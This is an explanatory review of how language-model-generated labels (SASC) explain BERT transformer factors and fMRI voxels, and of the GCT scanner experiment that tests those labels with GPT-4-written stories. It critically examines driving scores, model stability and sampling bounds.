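Explanations with higher scores were more often correct because nearly all the phrases written for an accurate label get high outputs from the module. A loosely related label also produces some phrases that the module doesn't respond to, and these lower the mean. The label "language", for example, covers a great deal of perfectly grammatical text. Differences between modules probably contribute too. A module with one clear theme produces a consistent list of n-grams, which makes the right label easier to find and also gives that label a high score.

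This relationship makes the score useful for real modules, where nobody knows the right answer. But the researchers built all 54 artificial modules to have a right answer that fits in a word or two. A label for a polysemantic module can score well and still cover only one theme.

All these recovery rates come from models from 2023 or earlier. Among four older OpenAI models, the larger ones wrote better explanations, so a current helper model might well do better than GPT-3. But no one appears to have published a repeat of the 54-module test with GPT-4 or anything newer, so the recovery rate for GCT's own version of SASC is unknown. A better helper model would also not help with phrases missing from the corpus.

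### Labels for units in BERT

Singh and colleagues next tried SASC on BERT, a language model from 2018, for which the correct explanations aren't known. They tried to explain "transformer factors" rather than single neurons. These factors are 1,500 recurring patterns that an earlier study had extracted from BERT's internal activity. A factor's strength in a given text is a single number, so the factor can serve as a module. The same factor can appear in any of 13 layers.

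People had already labelled some of the factors by hand, and Singh and colleagues compared 31 of these labels with SASC's. SASC's labels had the higher explanation score in 61% of cases, with a mean of 1.6, against 1.0 for the human labels. The researchers conclude that SASC's labels can be similar in quality to human ones.

The individual scores support that conclusion but not a stronger one. Two of SASC's labels scored 11.19 and 9.83, far above the rest. Without those two factors, the human labels have a slightly higher mean, about 1.1 against 1.0. SASC's 61% win rate is 19 wins out of 31, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven. The comparison also favours SASC, because SASC chose its labels using the same measure that decided the winner.

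The score also seems misleading for one of the two outliers. The human label for the factor was "Consecutive of noun (Enumerating)", meaning that it responds to lists of nouns. SASC's label, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", itself contains a list of nouns. If the helper model wrote similar lists when asked for matching phrases, they would have activated a factor that responds to lists, whatever the topic. The human label scored −0.83, perhaps because the helper model wrote phrases about enumeration without listing anything. The human label may well be the correct one, even though it scored more than ten standard deviations lower than SASC's.

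Human labels sometimes score higher than SASC's. For a factor that people had linked to the word "left" in the sense of leaving, SASC proposed "leaving or being left". In one layer, this explanation scored 0.90, while the human label, which begins with the word "left", scored 4.44. If the factor responds to the word more than to the idea, phrases such as "walking out of the room" would activate it only weakly.

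Over all the factors and layers, the mean explanation score was 1.77, and scores tended to be lower in deeper layers.

The researchers also checked whether the labels made sense in use by training simple classifiers on the factors and looking at the 25 that mattered most in each. For sorting news stories by subject, 96% of the labels were relevant to the task, compared with 44% for judging whether film reviews were positive and 35% for identifying emotions in tweets. The news result is less impressive than it looks because the 25 factors were not all different. In one classifier, the same factor appeared ten times, each from a different layer. Nine of those had a label about sports, and the tenth, from a deeper layer, was labelled "locations".

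### Labels for voxels

The mean explanation score for the 1,500 voxel models was 1.27, lower than for BERT's early layers and slightly higher than for its final layers. The two kinds of module may differ too much for this comparison to mean much. Compared with the BERT labels, more of the voxel labels concerned relationships, communication and family, or actions and physical perception.

Across the 1,500 voxels, the correlation between the explanation score and the encoding model's prediction error was only 0.01. The encoding models predicted all of these voxels fairly well, so a relationship might appear over a wider range of accuracy. But researchers can't use the explanation score to find the most accurate encoding models among the voxels they would consider testing.

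Singh and colleagues also made a first attempt to compare the labels with recorded brain responses. For each moment in the held-out stories, they took the words from two to eight seconds earlier and used Instructor to measure how close these were in meaning to the voxel's label. The mean rank correlation between this closeness and the recorded response was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.002.

That is clearly above zero, but much smaller than the mean correlation of 0.35 that the full encoding models achieved for the same voxels. The researchers point out that three stories may contain very few phrases that match a given label. Stories without any cooking, for example, can't test "food preparation". Closeness in an embedding is also a crude measure of whether a passage fits a label. The low correlation therefore isn't strong evidence against the labels, but it offers little support for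 them.

### What the labels leave out

SASC can only find patterns that show up within a few words. A voxel might respond when a story returns to a character from several minutes earlier, or when a speaker contradicts something they said before. A trigram is too short to contain either event. A network unit might respond to the first word of a text or to whatever follows a closing bracket, but n-grams cut out of a corpus don't show where they appeared in the text. Singh and colleagues list long context and position among the method's main limitations.

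Grammatical patterns are difficult both to identify and to score. Few show up in three words, and even when the list reveals one, the helper model has to write new examples of it from a prompt that mentions only a "concept". Some labels for BERT's earliest layer describe the form of words, such as "end in oss or osses", so SASC can pick up spelling patterns that are visible within a word. The noun-list factor shows that scoring can still go wrong when the pattern is one of form.

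The method also describes only the inputs that a module responds to most strongly. Two voxel models could have the same 50 highest-ranked phrases and differ on everything else, and SASC would give them the same label. One remedy is to use examples from the whole range of responses, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* does. It samples documents at several levels of activation and has a language model predict the level from the description. This is a variant of the scoring by predicted activations that OpenAI had used for network units.

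Researchers could also run SASC on the negative of an encoding model to label the text that lowers its prediction. Such a label would need careful wording. The GCT group subtracts each voxel's mean before fitting, so a negative prediction means only that the response should be below the voxel's average during the stories. The text might suppress activity, or it might lack whatever usually raises it.

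## Testing an explanation in the scanner with generated stories

The labels that SASC produced for voxels correlated only weakly with recorded responses, perhaps because three ordinary stories contain few passages about any one label. GCT addresses this by having a language model write new stories that cover every chosen topic. The same three people then return to the scanner to read them.

The design borrows from two older kinds of experiment, contrast-based studies and studies that fit encoding models to ordinary stories. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (Jain, Vo and colleagues, 2023) treats both as ways of studying the function that turns language into a voxel's response. Contrast-based studies are easy to interpret but cover only the categories the researcher picked. Studies that use ordinary stories cover far more and hold people's attention,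 but the topics in those stories overlap. A GCT story is a continuous narrative in which each paragraph has an assigned topic, so researchers can compare paragraphs much as they would compare categories in a contrast-based study.

### Writing the stories

Antonello and colleagues tested 17 voxels in each person, because 17 paragraphs make a story about as long as the podcast stories used to fit the encoding models. Most of the voxels were in the frontal lobe, the temporal lobe and the ventral visual stream, a series of visual areas along the underside of the brain. One person's labels included "measurements", "directions", "laughter", "death" and "hair & clothing".

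GPT-4 wrote each story in a single chat, one paragraph per prompt. The first prompt asks for the opening of "a long, coherent story" about one label, including several words related to the label. The prompt gives key n-grams as examples, which are phrases that raise the encoding model's prediction for that voxel. Each later prompt asks GPT-4 to continue the story consistently with a paragraph about a different label, again with examples. After 17 prompts, the story has one driving paragraph for each voxel.

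The researchers generated eight stories for each person by changing the random seed. Before the scans, they checked the paragraphs in two ways. A language model judged what fraction of each paragraph's trigrams were relevant to its label. The researchers also ran each paragraph through the encoding models of all 17 voxels to see whether it raised the prediction for the voxel it was meant to drive. They then kept the best two stories for participants S01 and S03 and the best six for S02. The preprint doesn't give an exact rule for "best", so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one in advance.

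The researchers chose the stories before scanning, so they couldn't have favoured the ones that happened to produce good recordings. But the stories are not a random sample of text about the labels. If the researchers used the encoding model's predictions to help choose them, an average paragraph about cooking would probably have less effect than the ones in the experiment.

### Reading in the scanner

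People almost certainly read the stories, with the words appearing on a screen at roughly the pace of conversation, but the preprint is inconsistent about this. Its section on data collection describes people listening to podcast stories over headphones in the new sessions too, while the main text and the description of the stories describe them reading. Microsoft Research uses both "hear" and "read" in its announcement. Reading is more likely because the preprint also reports a separate experiment that compares spoken versions of the stories with the original visual ones. The journal version should settle the question when it appears.

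Switching from listening to reading makes the test harder to pass. The researchers had fitted the encoding models to responses to speech, so a voxel that mainly followed the sound of the storyteller's voice should not respond to silent text, while one that responds to the topic of food should respond to both speech and text.

After scanning, the researchers aligned the images to correct for head movement. To remove slow drift, they smoothed each voxel's signal over a 120-second window and subtracted the result from the original signal. They cut 20 seconds from each end of the scan, which removed the silence around the story and the story's first and last ten seconds. Finally, they shifted and scaled each voxel's response to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A driving score of 0.2 therefore means a fifth of the standard deviation of the voxel's response over time, including noise.

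The drift correction probably makes the scores slightly too small, because a filter that removes slow changes also removes part of a real response that lasts a whole paragraph.

### Computing the driving score

Let R(v, j) be the mean response of voxel v during the paragraph written for voxel j. In a story with 17 paragraphs,

driving score of v = R(v, v) − (1/16) × (sum of R(v, j) over the other 16 paragraphs)

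The comparison text is therefore a mixture of the other 16 topics, some of which may be close to the voxel's own. In S02, for example, the paragraphs about directions, measurements and locations each tended to raise the responses of voxels with the other two labels. The paragraphs about communication and emotional expression also tended to raise the responses of each other's voxels. This overlap is expected if the labels are right, but it lowers the driving score. If three of the other 16 paragraphs raise a voxel's response as much as its own paragraph does, the score falls to 13/16 of what it would be against unrelated text.

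For each person, the researchers tested whether the average score over the 17 voxels was higher than expected by chance. They used a permutation test, which compares the responses during the driving paragraphs with those during paragraphs chosen at random from the same experiment. The test repeats the random choice many times, and the p-value is the fraction of choices that give an average at least as high as the real one. The test doesn't assume that the responses follow a bell curve.

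Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the kth by m/k. If the correction covers just three tests, one per person, it makes little difference, leaving the largest p-value at 0.020 and raising the middle one from 0.006 to 0.009.

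### Results

Responses rose in 41 of the 51 voxels, and the mean rise was 0.198 standard deviations. The effect was significant in all three people. In the table, s is the standard deviation of a voxel's mean responses across paragraphs, and the standard error is for a single voxel's driving score.

| Person | Stories | Driving paragraphs per voxel | Other paragraphs | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
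| S01 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 0.73 s | 0.020 |
| S02 | 6 | 6 | 96 | 0.42 s | below 0.00001 |
| S03 | 2 | 2 | 32 | 0.73 s | 0.009 |

If the labels had no effect, each voxel would have about an even chance of a positive score, and 51 independent voxels would produce 41 or more positive scores about seven times in a million. But voxels in the same person share stories and some of their noise, so this figure is too low, and the permutation test is the better guide.

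S02 has by far the lowest p-value. This is expected, because S02 read three times as many stories as the others. But S02 was also the pilot participant, and researchers usually try things out on a pilot before settling on a procedure. The results from S01 and S03 are therefore better evidence that the method works in someone new, even though their p-values are higher.

Head movement may also have made a difference. S01's head moved by an average of 0.27 millimetres between readings, compared with about 0.1 millimetres for the other two people. It moved more than half a millimetre in 9.4% of S01's readings, and the others had no movements that large. When the head moves, a voxel covers slightly different tissue from one reading to the next, which blurs the response. But S01's encoding models were less accurate to begin with (an average test correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.15 and 0.17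 for the others), so the labels may have been worse too. Three people are too few to separate the two explanations.

### How big the effect is

A rise of 0.2 standard deviations is best compared with the repeatable part of a voxel's response, because most of the variation in a single voxel is noise that no story can control. S02's 17 voxels had an average reliability of 0.15, so the repeatable part makes up about 15% of the variance and its standard deviation is √0.15, or about 0.39. The mean driving score in S02 was 0.26, about two-thirds of that. The labels therefore have a fairly large effect on the part of the signal that language could plausibly influence.

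Antonello and colleagues also estimated how high the scores in S02 could have been. For each voxel, they multiplied the driving score that the encoding model predicted by the model's noise-corrected accuracy on the generated stories. Some predictions for these stories were implausibly large, at more than ten standard deviations, so the researchers first cut them off at a limit. With limits of two, three and four standard deviations, the average ceiling was 0.53, 0.71 and 0.83, respectively. The measured average score was 49%, 37% and 32% of those ceilings.

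"Ceiling" is a misleading name for this estimate. With the limit at two standard deviations, four of the 17 voxels scored above their ceilings, including "negativity", which scored 0.20 against a ceiling of 0.03. The calculation uses the encoding model's prediction of how strongly a paragraph should drive the voxel, so errors in the model make the ceiling wrong too. The estimate gives a rough idea of how much room there is for improvement, and it depends heavily on where the researcher sets the limit.

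### How little data stands behind one label

The p-values apply to averages over 17 voxels. For a single label there is much less to go on. In S01 and S03, the score for "locations", say, would compare just two paragraphs with 32 others. If paragraph means vary independently with standard deviation s, the difference between an average of a paragraphs and an average of b paragraphs has a standard error of

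s × √(1/a + 1/b)

which comes to 0.73 s for 2 against 32 and 0.42 s for 6 against 96. The large number of comparison paragraphs hardly helps, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the few driving paragraphs.

The preprint doesn't report s, but the scores for S02 give a rough upper limit. The standard deviation of the 17 scores is 0.25. Because this includes real differences between the voxels as well as noise, the noise in a typical score is unlikely to be much above 0.25, so s is probably at most about 0.6 (0.25 divided by 0.42). If s is similar in the other two people, the error for one of their voxels could be as high as 0.44, more than twice the average effect.

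Even in S02, most individual labels remain uncertain. The three highest scores were 0.79 for "measurements", 0.60 for "food preparation" and 0.51 for "communication". Each is about twice that upper estimate of the error or more, though picking out the highest three of 17 will tend to pick out lucky ones. The scores for "time" (0.16) and "hair & clothing" (−0.10) are compatible with no effect and also with a modest real one. Three voxels in S02 had negative scores, and noise alone might account for some of them. (The next section looks at other causes of failure.)

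If the errors were independent, the average over 17 voxels would have an error about four times smaller than a single voxel's score. Averaging is how the study can show clear effects in each person while leaving most of the individual labels in doubt. The experiment therefore gives good support to the claim that GCT labels tend to work, but very little to a claim that one particular voxel in S03 responds to one particular topic.

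A firm answer about every label would require far more stories. With s at 0.6 and k stories of 17 paragraphs, the standard error is about 0.62/√k, so reducing it to 0.1 would take nearly 40 stories. Testing fewer voxels, with several paragraphs for each, would give firm answers with fewer stories.

The results are also little evidence about voxels outside the experiment, because the researchers chose voxels with high stability scores and expected their labels to be more reliable than most.

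### Whether the text causes the response

GCT has an advantage over recordings of podcast stories because the researcher decides what each paragraph is about before measuring the response. A podcast storyteller who mentions food may also be describing a family gathering, and the researcher can't control whether the two occur together. In GCT, a reliable difference in response between driving paragraphs and others must come from some difference in the text. Antonello and colleagues describe this as a causal test in which the explanation is the treatment and the fMRI response is the outcome, though they concede that it may not meet all the assumptions of the standard statistical framework for causal claims.

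The timing of the responses supports this. The voxel's response peaked about six seconds after a key n-gram appeared on the screen (p = 0.009), which is the usual delay for a blood-flow response. A slow change in alertness over the course of a story wouldn't follow individual phrases like this.

Because of the same delay, part of the response to one paragraph could spill over into the next, but in S02 the responses during the paragraphs next to a voxel's driving paragraph were slightly lower, by 0.119 standard deviations. This dip could raise the driving score, since the neighbouring paragraphs are part of the comparison, but only by about 0.015, because at most two of the 16 comparison paragraphs are neighbours. The drift correction may cause the dip, because subtracting a smoothed signal tends to lower the response on either side of a sustained rise.

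The researchers also tried driving two voxels together. They chose pairs of voxels that had unrelated labels and were in different parts of the brain. For each pair, the helper model wrote one paragraph for the first label alone, one that combined both labels, and one for the second label alone. A voxel generally responded when its own topic was present, whether or not the other topic was there too. If a voxel labelled "food preparation" responded only to cooking in one particular kind of scene, adding an unrelated topic might well have disrupted its response.

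Antonello and colleagues go further than their result supports when they conclude that the labels work for some reason beyond their topics tending to occur alongside whatever really drives the voxel. Adding a second, unrelated topic to a paragraph about cooking doesn't remove the things that normally come with cooking, such as knives, hands and kitchens. To test whether one of those drives the response, a researcher would need matched texts that differ only in the named concept.

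### How much the wording and presentation matter

Results varied widely from story to story, even within one person. Some of this is noise, but the wording of the prompts also seems to matter. In an alternative version, the prompts to GPT-4 specified an interesting first-person story with a plot and characters, and omitted the instruction to stay consistent with the story so far. Over S02's six stories, the default wording drove the voxels noticeably better, though with so few stories per version, some of the difference could be due to chance.

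Failures are hard to interpret because many different paragraphs could be written for the same label, and a different prompt could have produced a different score.

To check whether the effect depends on reading, the researchers converted five of S02's stories into speech with a commercial text-to-speech service. The spoken versions also raised responses on average (p < 0.01), though slightly less than the written ones. Antonello and colleagues suggest this was because the artificial voice was too unlike the voices of the human storytellers in the podcasts. Another possible reason is that S02 had presumably already read the same stories. The labels seem to apply to both reading and listening, at least in this person.

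The scanner records the whole brain while a person reads a driving paragraph, so averaging the responses during the paragraphs for one label gives a map of every area that responds to it. Microsoft points out that researchers can compare these maps with those from readable encoding models. Antonello and colleagues did this with the older model built on 985 word features. They paired each label with its nearest word, such as "cook" for "food preparation", and correlated the label's map with the word's map over the 10% of voxels that the older model predicted best.

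In S02, the correlation averaged 0.25 over 12 labels (p = 0.014). It was highest for "measurements" (0.46), "food preparation" and "laughter" (both 0.43) and slightly negative for "death". In S03, it averaged only 0.09, which could easily be chance (p = 0.213). S03 read only two stories, while S02 read six, so noisier maps may explain much of the difference. The agreement in S02 is useful because the readable model doesn't depend on LLaMA or OPT. However, the researchers fitted it to the same podcast recordings, so it could also reflect any quirks in them.

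### The key phrases in the prompts

A more serious problem with the design is that the story prompts also gave GPT-4 key n-grams taken from the encoding model and asked it to use them. Each driving paragraph was therefore written from both the explanation and a sample of the evidence behind it. This weakens Antonello and colleagues' argument that the results support the explanations because they built the experiment from the explanations and not directly from the encoding model.

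Suppose a voxel responds to cutting things, and its top-ranked phrases include "sliced cucumber" and "cut the apples". The helper model wrongly labels the voxel "food preparation". If GPT-4 then writes a paragraph about food preparation with these phrases as examples, the paragraph will contain a lot of cutting, so the voxel will respond and the wrong label will pass the test. A paragraph written from the label alone might have described someone stirring soup or kneading dough, and the voxel might not have responded.

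The same would happen with almost any label that GPT-4 could work into a paragraph with those phrases, probably including "kitchen tools" and "healthy eating". A high driving score in this design shows that the encoding model found phrases that raise the voxel's response, and that paragraphs built around those phrases also raise it in a new recording. This is a useful result about the model, but it is weaker evidence that the label correctly describes what the phrases have in common.

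Responses rose after the key n-grams, which makes this worry more serious because it suggests that these phrases contribute to the effect. The rise doesn't show how much of the effect would remain without them.

One result partly answers the objection. Some of the 500 voxels that GCT explained in each person were not targets but had the same label as one of the 17 targets. Antonello and colleagues measured how these untargeted voxels responded to the matching target's driving paragraph. The paragraph's n-grams were chosen for the target, so the label was the only deliberate link between the paragraph and the untargeted voxels. The untargeted voxels' responses still rose significantly, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the targets. The researchers think the targets did better because the n-grams specify the explanation in more detail than the label does.

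About three-quarters of the effect thus carried over to voxels that the paragraphs weren't written for. The true proportion could be higher. The targets had unusually high stability scores, so most of the untargeted voxels probably had less reliable labels, which would lower their average regardless of what the prompts contained.

But two voxels usually get the same label because their encoding models rank similar phrases highly. If the target voxel's list is full of phrases about cutting food, the list for another "food preparation" voxel may be too. Both would then respond to a paragraph about slicing vegetables, even if neither responds to food as such. The result therefore rules out the idea that the effect depends on phrases specific to one voxel. But voxels with the same label may still share a response to something narrower than the label, or different from it, that the phrases introduce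 into the story.

A similar analysis used clusters of voxels with similar encoding-model weights instead of voxels with identical labels. The driving paragraphs raised responses in these clusters too, but less reliably than in the targets. This analysis has the same limitation, since similar weights produce similar lists of phrases.

A more direct answer would need new stories. A researcher could have GPT-4 write paragraphs from the label alone, without examples, and remove any key n-grams that appear. Other paragraphs could use the key n-grams in a story about something else, such as a doctor who once sliced cucumbers for a living. If the label is right, the first kind of paragraph should raise the area's response nearly as much as the original did, and the second should raise it only to the extent that the phrases bring up food. Having other people or another language model write paragraphs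 from the label would also show whether it means the same thing to other readers.

### Driving a response without an explanation

Pouya Bashivan and colleagues (2019) ran one of the earlier experiments that drove brain responses without a verbal explanation. They used a deep network as a model of the monkey visual system and synthesized images to push chosen groups of neurons towards chosen levels of activity, adjusting each image until the model predicted those levels. The work that Wang and Ponce describe in the Harvard Gazette goes further by using the recorded neurons' responses to guide image generation.

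Tuckute and colleagues also used predicted responses to choose sentences for the human language network, a set of areas that respond strongly to language. They treated the network as a whole, whereas GCT targets single voxels and small regions.

These studies show why driving a brain area's response is not enough to establish an explanation of it. A good predictive model can supply effective stimuli by itself, so a response to a GCT story might be due more to the phrases selected with the encoding model than to the label. But GCT's stories start from a verbal hypothesis, so a researcher can also take a hypothesis from the existing literature and test it without first fitting an encoding model.

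Antonello and colleagues tried two ways of producing text without labels. One was to steer a language model as it wrote a story. They fitted an encoding model to the internal numbers of LLaMA-3 70B, then pushed those numbers during writing in the direction that should raise the predicted response of a chosen region. A weak push had little effect, while a very strong one often made the model repeat the same word fragment. At the best settings, the steered paragraphs raised the main encoding model's predictions for S02 but not for S03. Full stories made from steered paragraphs for S02 had considerably lower predicted driving scores than GCT stories. This comparison used only predictions, so it doesn't show which text would raise the region's actual response more.

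The researchers did test the other attempt in the scanner. They tried to produce a checkerboard pattern of high and low activity in S02's prefrontal cortex. They gave the pattern, as if it were a real fMRI recording, to an algorithm designed to recover the meaning of what a person is hearing from such recordings, then had ChatGPT make the output more coherent. One of the resulting passages moves from a mysterious letter to a parent's credit card with little connection. The stories did not consistently produce the pattern, and the encoding model predicted responses to them much less accurately than responses to GCT stories. It may be impossible for the brain to produce this pattern, but Antonello and colleagues mainly blame the text, which was hard to follow and very different from the podcasts used to fit the model.

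## Why some explanations fail, and how model stability predicts it

Ten of the 51 voxels in the GCT experiment did not respond more to their driving paragraphs than to the other paragraphs. Some of these failures are probably noise. Responses rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations in S02's voxels and by about 0.17 in those of S01 and S03. Suppose that every label's true effect was the average for its group, and that the error in one voxel's score was half the rough upper limit estimated earlier, or about 0.12 in S02 and 0.22 in the other two people. Chance alone would then push about eight of the 51 scores below zero.

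So ten failures don't necessarily mean that all ten labels are bad. Some may be, though, and a researcher would like to know which ones to trust before paying for scanner time.

### Where a test can go wrong

A label passes only if the paragraph matches it, the paragraph raises the encoding model's predicted response, and the voxel responds as predicted. Antonello and colleagues checked for problems in that order.

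The fraction of a paragraph's trigrams that were relevant to its label was unrelated to the driving score, with an average correlation of −0.05. How much the paragraphs raised the encoding model's prediction correlated slightly better with the score, averaging 0.19, and the correlation was positive in two of the three people.

If a paragraph matches its label and raises the model's prediction, but the voxel doesn't respond, either the recording was too noisy to show the response or the model was wrong about the voxel. The researchers therefore examined the encoding model.

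However, the correlations are too uncertain to rule out the text as a cause of the failures. With 17 voxels per person, the average of three correlations has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3, so −0.05 and 0.19 are both compatible with zero and with each other. Noise in the driving scores also shrinks any correlation with them. If half of the variance in the scores is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35. The scores for S01 and S03, who read only two stories each, may well be noisier than that.

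The researchers had also checked the paragraphs before the scans, so the near-zero correlation may simply mean that the checks worked. If nearly all the paragraphs matched their labels well, the small differences that remained would predict little, even if matching matters a lot. A set of deliberately poor paragraphs would probably have given a much higher correlation.

### The stability score

The stability score is the correlation between the predictions of a voxel's LLaMA and OPT encoding models over every distinct n-gram in the podcast stories:

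stability score = correlation over n-grams g of f_LLaMA(g) and f_OPT(g)

Here is a small example with five n-grams and invented predictions. The LLaMA models of voxels A and B happen to make the same predictions, but their OPT models don't.

| N-gram | LLaMA model (A and B) | OPT model (A) | OPT model (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sliced cucumber | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| cut the apples | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
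| one o'clock | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| my brother | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| the old road | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For voxel A, the models rank the top two phrases in opposite orders, but both phrases are about food, and the stability score is 0.96. For voxel B, the OPT model ranks "one o'clock" highest, and the score is only 0.22. GCT uses only the LLaMA model to label single voxels, so it would probably label both "food preparation". Only the stability score would show that voxel B's label depends on the choice of language model.

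Antonello and colleagues report that the accuracy of explanations is closely related to the stability and predictive power of the encoding models. Microsoft Research also reports that scanner experiments confirmed explanations more reliably when the model was more stable. This makes stability a better guide than either the text match or the model's response to the paragraphs. But 17 voxels are too few to measure the link precisely. An observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8.

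The score also covers all the n-grams, while SASC bases its label on only the top 50. Suppose that predictions for the roughly 140,000 trigrams follow a bell curve and that the OPT and LLaMA models have a stability score of 0.6, the cutoff that the GCT group later used in its search for new regions. The LLaMA model's top 50 trigrams would then average only about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean in the OPT model, which is around 2,000th place. Two models could therefore meet the cutoff and share very few of their top phrases. A more direct check would be to run SASC on both models and see whether the labels mean the same thing.

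### Why agreement might matter

The score comes from the predictability, computability and stability (PCS) framework, which Bin Yu and Karl Kumbier published in 2020. In this framework, a model should first predict new data well, and conclusions drawn from it should then hold under reasonable changes to the data and the analysis. Researchers have no strong scientific reason to prefer LLaMA to OPT for explaining a voxel, so a label that depends on that choice probably reflects the language model more than the brain.

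An earlier method from Yu's group, DeepTune, applied the same idea to neurons in V4, a visual area of the cortex. Abbasi-Asl and colleagues (2018) fitted several models to each neuron and looked for images that the models consistently predicted would excite it.

*Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* makes a similar case for models of human vision. It measures stability by how similar the images that activate a voxel are to one another, and treats stability as necessary for a reliable interpretation. The researchers removed the less important filters from the neural networks behind their encoding models. The smaller models were more stable and predicted about as well as the originals.

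This shows that stability and predictive accuracy can diverge. Microsoft Research blurs the two when it says explanations were most trustworthy where the models were "strongest" and then describes those models as the most stable. The compression result also shows that a researcher can raise stability by changing the model, without learning anything new about the voxel. In an extreme case, two encoding models that relied only on how common a word is could agree perfectly and still be useless for explaining what a voxel responds to.

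### Other reasons for the link

Stability might predict driving scores because a stable model gives a more accurate label, but the experiment doesn't rule out other reasons.

Differences in signal quality would produce a link between stability and driving scores even if all the labels were equally good. When a voxel's recording is noisy, ridge regression fits some of the noise, and fits it differently with LLaMA's features than with OPT's. The predictions then disagree, so the stability score is low. Noise also lowers the driving score directly, because that score is measured in standard deviations of the whole response, including noise. Two voxels could have equally accurate labels, each of which raises the repeatable part of the response by half of that part's standard deviation. If the repeatable part makes up 30% of the variance in one voxel and 10% in the other, their driving scores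 will be about 0.27 and 0.16.

Researchers can allow for noise when they compare voxels. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, for example, divided the variance each voxel's model explained by the most that any model could explain, given the noise in the data. A similar correction would help here, although dividing by a very low reliability gives erratic results, as the impossible corrected correlations in S02 showed. Comparing voxels of similar reliability, to see whether the more stable ones still have higher driving scores, would be safer.

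Two models can also agree and both be wrong. LLaMA and OPT are both large models trained to predict the next word in much the same kind of text, and the researchers fitted both encoding models to the same recordings. If the podcast storytellers usually mention food while describing family gatherings, both models may predict a strong response to food in a voxel that actually responds to family. The wrong label would then get a high stability score. For regions of interest, Antonello and colleagues chose explanations using the average output of the two models, which reduces errors that only one model makes, but not errors that both make.

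A researcher could test for some of these shared errors by fitting the LLaMA model to half of the stories and the OPT model to the other half. The noise would then differ between the two fits, so it would be less likely to make the models agree. Splitting the stories wouldn't help much to tell responses to food from responses to family, because the two topics could occur together in both halves.

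Drawing all the targets from each person's 40 most stable voxels limits the evidence further. If stability scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation among the top 40 is about 0.4 times that among all 500. A correlation of 0.5 over the full range would shrink to about 0.22 in this group.

A link that shows up in a narrow range of stability may be much stronger over a wide one, which in one way strengthens the finding. But the researchers didn't target any voxels with low stability, so the experiment can't show how often labels for such voxels fail, or how much the filter helps. The closest comparison is with untargeted voxels that shared a label with a target, which responded slightly less. These probably had lower stability on average, but the phrases in the stories gave the targets an advantage regardless of stability. The researchers also picked the final 17 voxels by hand, which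 is a problem because someone choosing a varied set of labels may also tend to choose clear and sensible ones.

### A fairer test

A fairer test would draw voxels at random from each part of the stability range, including the bottom, and match the groups for reliability. It would also need more voxels. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 requires about 29 voxels, and a correlation of 0.3 requires about 85. These figures apply to the measured correlation, which noise in the driving scores weakens, so each voxel also needs several driving paragraphs.

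The test should also include a rival predictor, the encoding model's error on unusual text, which is the most direct measure of whether the model can handle such text. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* does this for images, fitting models to responses to natural images and then testing them on the same eight people's responses to 284 synthetic images. For GCT, someone could record responses to a varied set of generated stories, measure each model's error on them, and use the error to predict which labels would succeed in later stories. If the error predicted success better than the stability score did, there would be little reason to use agreement between models as a substitute, except that agreement can be measured without new recordings.

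### When the inputs change

The stability score compares two models on the same n-grams. But even with the model fixed, a different collection of inputs might lead to a different label. In SASC, this collection is the corpus. Researchers who study vision networks call it the probing dataset.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed this problem for units in vision networks. The methods they studied start with a fixed list of concepts, such as "cat" or "signage". They run a set of images through the network, measure how closely each concept's presence matches the unit's activation, and pick the concept that matches best. That concept may not be a good match for the unit's activation on other images.

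Yan and colleagues treat explaining a unit as the reverse of a standard machine learning problem. Explaining a unit means searching for a human label that fits it, whereas training means searching for a network that fits human labels. In both cases, searching many options can turn up one that fits the sample by luck. The remedy is a bound that holds for all the options at once.

Suppose the measure of fit is accuracy, meaning the fraction of images on which the unit is active and the concept is present, or the unit is inactive and the concept is absent. If the images are an independent random sample of size n, and the list contains |C| concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the measured accuracy of every concept is within

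r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The chosen concept could have measured too high by r, and the best one too low by r, so the chosen concept is at most 2r worse than the best in the list. With 10,000 images, 1,198 concepts and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023 and the gap is at most about 0.046. A longer list makes little difference. With 20,000 concepts, the gap is still only about 0.052.

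This guarantee can mean very little for a unit that is rarely active. In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the unit counts as active on 5% of images, so a perfect label would have an accuracy of 1 and a concept that appears in no image would have an accuracy of 0.95. A gap of 0.046 is nearly as large as the 0.05 difference between them.

Their two simulated concepts show the same problem. One appears in 5% of images and overlaps well with the unit's activity, and the other appears in only 0.1% of images, yet their accuracies are 0.96 and 0.95. A better measure is intersection over union, which is the fraction of images with both the concept and an active unit among images with at least one of the two. The common concept scores 0.43 and the rare one 0.02. Accuracy stabilized fastest as the sample grew, but a measure can stabilize quickly and still barely distinguish a good label from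 a bad one.

Rare concepts also need far more data. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that the unit responds more to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. The error bound for AUROC implies that a concept in 0.1% of images needs about 48 times as many images as a concept in 5% to reach the same margin of error. A narrow voxel label such as "birthdays" probably has a similar problem, since few stories mention them.

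To measure how much a label depends on the sample, Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original images, with replacement, so some images appear more than once and about 37% don't appear at all. They run the labelling method on the new sample, repeat this 100 times, and count how often the method chooses each concept. Starting with the most frequent, they add concepts to a list until those concepts account for at least a chosen number of the 100 runs, typically 95. This gives a short list of plausible labels for the unit instead of one.

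They tried this with two labelling methods on three networks. Network Dissection compares a unit's activity with images in which people have marked where each concept appears. CLIP-Dissect gets its concepts from a model trained on images and text together. The table shows how often the most frequent concept was chosen and how many concepts were needed to cover 90% of the runs, both averaged over units.

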